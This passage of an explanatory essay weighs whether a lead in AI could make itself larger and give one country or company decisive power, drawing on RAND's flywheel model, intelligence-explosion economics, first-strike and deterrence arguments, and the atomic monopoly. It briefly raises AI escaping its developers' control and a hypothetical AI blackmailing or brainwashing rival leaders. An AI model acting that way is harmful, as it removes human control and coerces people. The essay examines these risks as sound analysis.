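The delay would add three months to Moonshot's average lag even if its models were as good on release as before. The lag would probably grow by more than that, because the company would also have fewer chips for training. Gaps between one company's releases used to matter less because another Chinese company soon published something better, but the new rule affects all of them at once. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) names DeepSeek as another company whose flagship models are stalling. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

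These are forecasts from the first days of the rule, and Chinese developers have found ways around earlier rules. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company says a new design lets it perform as well as models three or four times its size. Its delayed GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, may not appear until early 2027 or later.

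Companies also need chips to run models, and Epoch AI found that demand for this computing power seems to be growing much faster than supply. A company that matches a rival's best model six months later may still be able to run only a fraction as many copies. For work that thousands of copies can share, such as searching software for flaws, this leaves a capability gap that better algorithms only partly close.

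## When a lead makes itself larger

If AI capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable.

Kokotajlo's 2019 case for a decisive strategic advantage started from a forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. But if progress ran that much faster, a lead of between four months and three years might be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and he thought leads of about a year were normal in technology.

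One objection was that the leader would have to make discoveries faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which every project can use all public discoveries plus any it has kept to itself. The project with the most private discoveries can then use the most discoveries overall, even if everyone else together discovers far more. He expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly while research sped up enormously, because the people and institutions would be much the same. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets are harder to keep across a whole economy than within one project.

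The weakness of this argument is that a lead in discoveries is different from a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 60 discoveries that the second project lacks, and the second project makes 10 a month, so it is six months behind. If everybody's research becomes ten times faster, the second project can make the same 60 discoveries in 18 days, and the leader needs 600 private discoveries to stay six months ahead. It might get them if its own discoveries made it faster. But if most of the speed-up comes from public knowledge, both projects accelerate together and the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo later accepted that he had confused the two measures, though he still thought a decisive lead was possible.

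His argument therefore depends on whether a lead is self-reinforcing, meaning that it raises its holder's rate of improvement relative to rivals.

### A model of widening gaps

In Tobias Sytsma's model for RAND, a leader and a follower each produce goods using capital, human workers and artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do any job a person can. The leader may have better AI, use more of it across its economy, or own more of the hardware that runs it. The model measures each gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so a gap of zero means they are equal and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

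Let T, D and H be the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and Y the gap in income per person. Once any initial head start has ended, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change at these yearly rates:

- Technology: λx T + βD
- Deployment: ρT + λz D
- Hardware: λh H + μY

Each λ describes how a gap changes on its own. It is negative if the gap closes as the follower copies the leader. The other letters describe the feedback between gaps. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and a richer economy can buy more hardware (μ).

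A lead can grow through these loops even if λx and λz are both negative. The technology gap grows if what the leader learns from deployment outweighs what the follower copies, which requires T/D to be less than β/|λx|. The deployment gap grows if T/D is greater than |λz|/ρ. Both can grow together only if |λz|/ρ is less than β/|λx|, or

βρ > λxλz.

The left side is the strength of the loop between technology and deployment, and the right side is how quickly the two leads fade. If the condition holds, even a tiny lead eventually grows. RAND calls this a development flywheel, and it doesn't require AI to improve itself.

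Suppose λx is −0.14 and λz is −0.17. Without any loops, a technology gap would halve in about five years. A deployment gap would halve in about four, roughly the time smartphones took to go from 10 to 50 per cent adoption. The product λxλz is 0.024.

| β and ρ (equal) | βρ | What eventually happens to the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Halve about every 13 years |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | Halve about every 160 years |
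| 0.2 | 0.04 | Double about every 15 years |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | Double about every 3 years |

Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the ratio. A leader whose AI is twice as good as its rival's would have AI four times as good after the gap doubles once and 16 times as good after it doubles again. A fairly small difference in the strength of the loop therefore determines whether a lead fades or becomes enormous. Nobody has measured β or ρ, and Sytsma let each range from 0 to 1 because there was no evidence to narrow it.

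#### When hardware is scarce

If the leader runs short of hardware, it cannot deploy as much AI as it would like, and it learns only from the AI it can run. This slows the flywheel, but it also creates another loop. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more again. If investment responds quickly to profits, the condition for the lead to grow becomes

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

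Suppose λx is −0.14 and λh is −0.2. For a lead to grow, β then has to be above 0.14 if μ is 0.1, above 0.42 if μ is 0.05, and above 2.7 if μ is 0.01. The last figure is far outside the range that RAND considered. A μ of 0.1 means putting 10 per cent of national income into AI infrastructure each year, which is an effort on a wartime scale. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 was about 0.4 per cent of world output. With these values, spending would have to be many times higher than that for the hardware loop to make a lead grow.

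#### Why campaigns rarely build up a lead

Political campaigns have similar loops. Contacting voters produces data that improves the campaign's models, and better models make each contact more useful. But a campaign's lead fades quickly. Although the party keeps its voter file, its findings about who is persuadable can go out of date within months, and most of the campaign organisation disbands after the election.

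Suppose a campaign loses nine-tenths of its lead, in both the quality of its tools and how widely it uses them, between one presidential election and the next. Then λx and λz are both about −0.58, and for the lead to grow, β and ρ would each have to exceed 0.58, nearly four times the level needed in the AI example.

Winning helps a little, since a sitting president can start preparing early. But a victory doesn't multiply a campaign's budget the way profits can multiply a company's, and defeat can prompt the losers to invest, as the Republicans did after 2012.

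### What the simulations found

Since the true values are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to profits either quickly or slowly.

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | 21% |
| The lead grows, but the income gap is less than a hundredfold after 20 years | 28% |
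| The income gap reaches a hundredfold within 20 years | 51% |

For two equal economies to end up a hundredfold apart in 20 years, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, so a lead can grow very slowly. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 per cent but hardly changed how often the lead faded. The loops determined whether the lead grew at all, while the head start mostly affected how far ahead the leader got.

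In 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, λx was positive, meaning a lead in technology made itself larger without help from deployment or hardware. According to RAND's summary of the research, the median time to a hundredfold gap in these runs was about 10 years, and a few took only three. The other 82 runs had a median of about 14.5 years, and all but two relied mainly on the hardware loop.

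#### Why half the runs is not a 50 per cent chance

These shares depend on which values Sytsma sampled. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in over 60 per cent of draws. A positive λx makes the lead grow for any combination of the other values within their ranges, so it guaranteed the growth in most of the runs where the lead grew.

Separating the two cases is more informative. About 2,500 runs had a positive λx, and roughly 78 per cent of them reached a hundredfold gap. About 1,500 had a negative λx, and only about 5 per cent of those did. Someone who accepted the other ranges but thought there was a 10 per cent chance that technology is self-reinforcing would expect a hundredfold gap about 13 per cent of the time, not 51 per cent.

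The upper limit of 0.50 rests mostly on assumptions. RAND took an estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year, and assumed that automated research would quadruple that rate. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after rivals have copied what they can. Applying both fractions to the speed-up gives 0.53, which he rounded to 0.50. If only a tenth of the speed-up remained, the limit would be about 0.2, and λx would be positive in about 40 per cent of draws.

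The calculation also models faster research as though it were a feedback loop, which is a much stronger assumption than a constant speedup. If the leader's research simply became four times as fast, the logarithmic gap would grow by the same amount every year. A positive λx makes it grow by more each year as the gap widens.

Other simplifications could push the result either way. The model has only two sides, so followers cannot form alliances. AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, and catch-up rates stay constant, although a follower might put more effort into copying as it fell further behind. Sytsma notes that if the model allowed for this, fewer leads would grow, and unlimited growth could become a very large but finite gap.

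### Acting early and acting late

RAND also tested two policies a follower could use once the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and infrastructure construction. Ecosystem containment limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

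| Policy begun at a fivefold gap | Technology self-reinforcing | Technology not self-reinforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Strong denial worked about a quarter of the time against self-reinforcing technology if it began early enough, but its success rate fell quickly as the gap widened. Sytsma concludes that weak early action does more than strong late action. This conclusion fits the self-reinforcing cases better than the others. When technology was not self-reinforcing, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and even at a fivefold gap, tripling the policy's strength raised its success rate from 30 to 93 per cent.

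Part of the difference between the columns comes from how Sytsma defined the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so if λx is 0.3, the technology gap keeps widening by itself. The model also leaves out how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's supply of chips. In the best-known real case of denial, American export controls on chips for China, the leader imposes the controls.

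### Whether AI research now feeds on itself

Whether λx could be positive depends largely on whether better AI makes AI research faster. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an explosion isn't guaranteed, because the difficulty of making discoveries may grow faster than machines' ability to make them.

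Economists describe this race with a number called the returns to research, r. If doubling the research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for discoveries getting harder, and each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

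Small differences in r greatly change how long repeated doublings take. Suppose the first doubling takes a month, and twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, then take 25 months if r is 0.8, 10 months if r is 1, and about 6 months if r is 1.2.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Estimates of how long AI software takes to double in efficiency ranged from about eight months for training language models to about four months for running them, and Eth and Davidson settled on six. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which puts r above 1. They also cited an analysis of algorithms of every kind, which found that nearly half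 had barely improved over several decades, so past progress in AI doesn't guarantee that much improvement remains.

A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives a chance of about 60 per cent that progress would at first keep accelerating. It also estimates that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Even these wide ranges may be too narrow. One reader objected that half the inputs to one estimate of the speed-up came from guesses by five employees of AI companies. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement between experts in the field to poor data and models.

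#### The shortage of chips for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. If a company had a million times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of them might have to wait. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more thinking can replace more experiments. Suppose that thinking and experiments start out equally important and σ is 0.5. Research output is then

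R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E),

where L is the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimental computing power, both starting at 1. If E stays at 1, R can never exceed 2, however large L becomes. If σ is well above 1, there is no such limit.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate σ from companies' spending. In its baseline model, thinking and computing power were strong substitutes. In a second model, where experiments need more computing power as the best AI models grow, σ was about zero, so extra thinking alone would achieve almost nothing. The data were not sufficient to determine which model was right. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training, so researchers could run more of them on the same chips. But this helps less if the ideas that matter can only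 be tested at full scale.

People could also be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between two effects of better technology, getting more research from each chip and taking over tasks that only people could do before. The tasks in its model are complements, so doing more of one cannot replace another. A thousand times as many AI programmers would add little if people still had to choose every experiment.

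#### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used recent data to estimate how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, which is also used to compare open-weight and closed models. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. Research effort and efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year, so they assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields 1 per cent more efficiency. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the resulting 0.065-point gain must therefore make research at least 1 per cent more productive. This is equivalent to a productivity increase of at least about 15 per cent for each point gained.

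Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since companies introduced AI agents that write code. On that estimate, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6 per cent. AI is speeding up its own development, but the effect would fade if the growth in chips and staff stopped. They also found signs that the effect is strengthening, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

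The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The 15 per cent threshold assumes that efficiency triples each year, but one estimate the paper lists has it growing tenfold. If that estimate is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which AI research has already passed. But if research effort has been growing faster than threefold, the threshold rises. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so its total research effort may be growing much faster than before.

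The evidence on how much AI helps researchers also varies a lot. In a survey by the evaluation group METR, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures all suggest that AI raises productivity, but none directly measures progress in AI. People may misjudge their own productivity, and useful discoveries may not increase as fast as the amount of code. In developers' own tests, the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but usually failed at complex debugging.

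An acceleration might also be short or narrow. If software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving as quickly at other work. A company with that AI would be far ahead on AI research but only a little ahead on most of what its customers pay for.

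#### Whose research speeds up

An intelligence explosion widens the leader's advantage only if the leader uses something its rivals cannot get, such as an unreleased model or many more chips to run models on. If every company can rent the best model, they all get the same help with their research and accelerate together.

Suppose a leader's private model scores 8 points higher on Epoch AI's index than anything its rival can use. If each point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, the leader's research would be about twice as productive as the rival's. At 15 per cent, it would be about three times as productive. This advantage would disappear if the leader released the model or the rival built one as good. A company that wanted its lead to grow would therefore have a reason to keep its best models to itself, but it would give up the revenue from selling them.

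That revenue can pay for more chips, and so for the hardware loop in Sytsma's model. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is clearly happening at AI companies already, although investors acting on their expectations fund more of the spending than customers do. The effect on the wider economy is much harder to see. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

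### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks what would happen if economies behaved like the AI research in these models. Countries today grow roughly exponentially, so two that grow at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. But if AI and robots could do all the work, an economy could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy grew, and the larger of two economies would grow faster.

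Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

in which Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time, and k sets the speed. An economy's growth rate is then proportional to its size. Suppose that the world has two economies, of sizes 60 and 40, and that they start by growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
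| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The smaller economy reaches a size of 60 after about eight years and stays eight years behind. As in Kokotajlo's argument, a fixed lead in time becomes an enormous lead in size. The formula makes the larger economy infinite before the end of the seventeenth year, so it can describe only a limited period before some resource runs out. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

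If smaller countries trade freely, they can grow together as one large economy, so a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, though it and its allies together already have more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. If an economy with a quarter of world output grew to eight times its size while the others stood still, it would have 73 per cent.

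A country that cut itself off from other economies would lose a lot at first, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to work out for itself how to make the machines that the Dutch company ASML supplies for producing advanced chips. Davidson thinks a leader might accept this loss if it could grow fast enough to recover within months or weeks, or might separate gradually.

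#### The problem of keeping technology at home

Davidson finds it much harder to answer the objection that followers would copy the leader's technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. AI companies would compete to sell their services there. German factories, for example, might build the first advanced robots with instructions from American AI, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales.

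One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets. This is a good answer to the worry about spies, but trade could still reveal secrets, because a foreign customer can take apart a robot it has bought.

Current American policy could also widen the country's lead in some ways and narrow it in others. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries grew much faster than the rest, and describes how the government is pursuing American dominance, partly by exporting American technology. Exports would earn money and might make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they would also spread the technology that a country trying to outgrow the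 world would need to keep to itself.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending existing controls on AI chips. A country might also try to claim the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60 per cent of world output might get only about 60 per cent of those resources, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything.

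#### One company

Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to use that AI to acquire more physical capital, such as machines and buildings, than everyone else combined before a rival caught up or a government stopped it.

The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. If the company started with $1 trillion and could double it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson himself estimated that, soon after AGI arrived, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later said that faster doubling was more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software came first.

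## Whether an AI lead gives power over rival states

A country with a hundred times its rival's income might still be unable to give that rival orders. North Korea is very poor, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. To gain power over other states, a state that leads in AI would have to turn its lead into armed force or another form of pressure before its rivals could stop it.

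### The argument for dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines the "dominance doctrine" as the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The argument has six steps when applied to states.

1. The country with the best AI uses it to improve AI faster than its rivals can.
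2. Its AI does military research, so it designs new weapons years before anyone else.
3. Robots and automated factories produce those weapons in huge numbers.
4. The weapons can destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival uses them.
5. Rivals fail to copy, sabotage or attack the project in time.
6. The country makes other states obey it, by force, threats or offers.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* dealt mostly with the race between AI projects. He argued that the faster AI went from human-level to far superhuman ability, the less likely it was that two projects would make the transition at the same time.

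Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gives the fullest account of how this would produce military power in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robot factories would then produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

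His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Like Kokotajlo, he expects AI to speed up progress so much that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

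Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put more weight on chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that if China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and they might use it to build even smarter AI and so turn a temporary lead into a durable advantage.

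However, he thought that even if both countries had equally good AI, China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses and drawing on its large industrial base. This part of his argument supports the critics, because it implies that how a country uses its AI can matter more than having the better AI.

On this argument, the leading country could gain power over its rivals without a war. Aschenbrenner proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept limits on superintelligence. The argument assumes that the leading country stays in control of its own AI. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main disagreement between people who expect dominance and people who expect human extinction.

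### How far ahead is far enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. There may be no single step in AI capability large enough to let a country dominate a rival one level behind, although people who favour racing tend to imagine a level that can dominate everything weaker. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

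The gaps researchers have measured so far are small by this standard. If progress ran ten times as fast and Chinese developers stayed three to eight months behind, the American lead would equal two and a half to seven years of ordinary military progress, well short of the coalition's 20 to 30 years. A six-month lead would equal 25 years only if progress ran 50 times as fast.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But even that acceleration would not produce a capability gap like the one in the Gulf War unless the lead also grew.

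Aschenbrenner replies that a lead of only months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the leader might have superhuman AI while its rival had only human-level AI. The leader could then use hacking, limited drone swarms or new biological weapons without waiting to rebuild its whole army. This is possible, but it depends on the lead reinforcing itself, which may not happen. An intelligence explosion might also move too fast for the leader to keep control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no country would have the advantage in that case.

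### From invention to use

The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a better weapon design is of little use until someone builds the weapon and soldiers learn to use it. If an AI worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, a country would still need factories and suppliers, and would have to make thousands of small decisions about production. Its armed forces would have to make thousands more about organisation and training. The people making those decisions disagree about priorities and often know things that nobody else does, and a better design doesn't remove these problems.

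Horowitz (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that armed forces are often slow to adopt new tools. He writes that people typically trust a technology too much at first and too little once it has improved. A country with the better AI could therefore use it badly, either by over-relying on it or by underusing it. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, agrees that procurement rules and caution may slow adoption, but expects competition to make delay intolerable.

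Jeffrey Ding applies a similar argument to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in many industries, more widely than their rivals do. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. It could do this partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers.

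The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the leader's AI raises productivity by 50 per cent wherever people use it and the follower's by 30 per cent. If a fifth of the leader's economy uses AI and half of the follower's does, the leader's productivity rises by 10 per cent overall and the follower's by 15 per cent.

In 2023, Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to war. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has advanced too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon.

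In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI might be able to design a good missile well before it can plan a war well, because nobody can check a war plan in advance.

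The strongest argument for faster adoption is that AI, unlike electricity and machine tools, might do much of the work itself by planning factories, writing training manuals and running robots. But existing factories would still have to build the first robots. Even at Davidson's estimated rate of one doubling a year, a country would need more than three years to increase its weapons output tenfold, and rivals could see the new factories being built.

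### Nuclear retaliation

Fearon's main objection would hold even if the leader got all the weapons it wanted. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to be confident of preventing nearly all retaliation, because even one or two bombs could kill millions of people.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of tiny drones would sabotage them, and cheap interceptors would stop any remaining missiles.

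Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has the same, independent chance of destroying each one. The last column of the table adds a missile defence that stops nine in ten of the surviving warheads.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left | Chance that none is left | Chance that none gets past the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost 0% | 5% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 74% |
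| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% | 99.7% |

The attacker therefore needs extremely high reliability. In practice, failures would not be independent, because one submarine that escaped detection could save dozens of warheads. But a cyberattack that disabled the rival's whole command system could stop all 300 at once, so hacking might be more promising than hunting for each weapon.

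Fearon answers that a country can keep its command system disconnected from outside networks. It could get around missile defences by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. It could make some decisions by tossing a coin, which no intelligence could predict. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, so it would have to rely on simulations built on incomplete information. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the rival's leaders, though he doubts nuclear weapons would be the worst problem in that case.

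People who take superintelligence seriously often accept that it would be hard to use it to undermine mutual assured destruction, the situation in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that a nation with superintelligence might have several ways to do this, but calls it "a high bar".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would be worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I a fixed cost. The prize has to be worth at least

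V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is small, a strike with a 5 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth about 19 times the damage from retaliation. At 74 per cent, the prize has to be worth only about a third of the damage, and at 97 per cent, about 3 per cent of it. Improving reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent per warhead could therefore make a strike tempting when it would otherwise have been absurd.

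The paper then assumes that the loser of a race to AGI would have no credible way to retaliate, and concludes that deterrence would fail. This conclusion follows from the assumption, but Fearon disputes the assumption.

A threatened country could also make retaliation more automatic. During the Cold War the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that, by most accounts, would give local commanders authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and the leadership didn't respond. Horowitz argues that countries are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they are confident they can retaliate. If an American AI lead weakened that confidence in Russia or China, those countries might therefore hand more decisions to machines.

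This would make a disarming attack harder but an accidental war more likely. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a malfunction, which an automated system might not have done.

Even if nuclear weapons protect a country from conquest, they don't protect all its interests. Fearon claims only that a nuclear power could resist coercion over interests it considers truly vital. A country that leads in AI might still win disputes over trade, technology or distant allies, because nobody would credibly threaten nuclear war over them.

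### Theft, sabotage and striking first

Rivals might act before the leader has finished, for example by stealing its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would protect a company against the best-resourced state attackers. In 2025 experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. A rival that stole a model would still need chips and skilled staff to run and improve it.

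Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that superintelligence could bring dominance, but they expect rivals to stop anyone from getting it. In 2025 they proposed that states deter one another from trying, an arrangement they called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a threatening AI project could respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

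Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see two main weaknesses in the proposal. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy better algorithms or chip designs, so attacks would probably only delay progress. Cyberattacks have also seldom had much effect, even in wars between countries that are good at them. If AI helped companies defend their systems, missiles might be rivals' only remaining option. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced model was inside.

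Rivals might also attack because they overestimated what AI could do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think a decisive strategic advantage may be technically impossible, but point out that a government might still start a war to prevent one. It would have to believe that such an advantage was possible, that the United States was about to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the government's survival. If the government gave each of these an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the danger at one in eight. It might find that risk tolerable, especially if it expected to catch up later.

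Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States could make war less likely by showing restraint, but they describe two obstacles. If AI made the United States enormously more powerful, the country might face few consequences for breaking a promise that would be damaging to break today. A later government also might not share the intentions of the one that made the promise.

Uncertainty about who is ahead could make matters worse. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries might each believe they would win a war. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already hacked its systems.

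These obstacles affect whether racing is worthwhile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a game. In the usual argument for racing, a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so it does better by racing whatever the rival does. They lower the score for racing alone to 3, because dominance is doubtful, and the score when both race to 1, because of the dangers. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, though it still does better by racing if its rival races, getting 1 point instead of 0. The numbers only show an order of preference, and someone more confident of dominance could reasonably restore the 4.

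### The American nuclear monopoly

Experts and officials often compare superintelligence to the atomic bomb, as Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with one. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that Americans seriously discussed using the monopoly to become an unchallengeable world power. One option was to build up the arsenal, threaten a nuclear attack and carry it out if necessary.

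The government instead tried to negotiate. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control from July 1944 to June 1946. Under the best known, the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its bombs once an international authority controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and could punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the two sides never agreed.

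The nuclear monopoly also did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union's actions. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain, but it relied on supplying the city by air until the blockade ended 11 months later. The bomb may have deterred the Soviet Union from shooting down the supply planes or invading western Europe. This could have been a very large benefit, but nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had not had the bomb.

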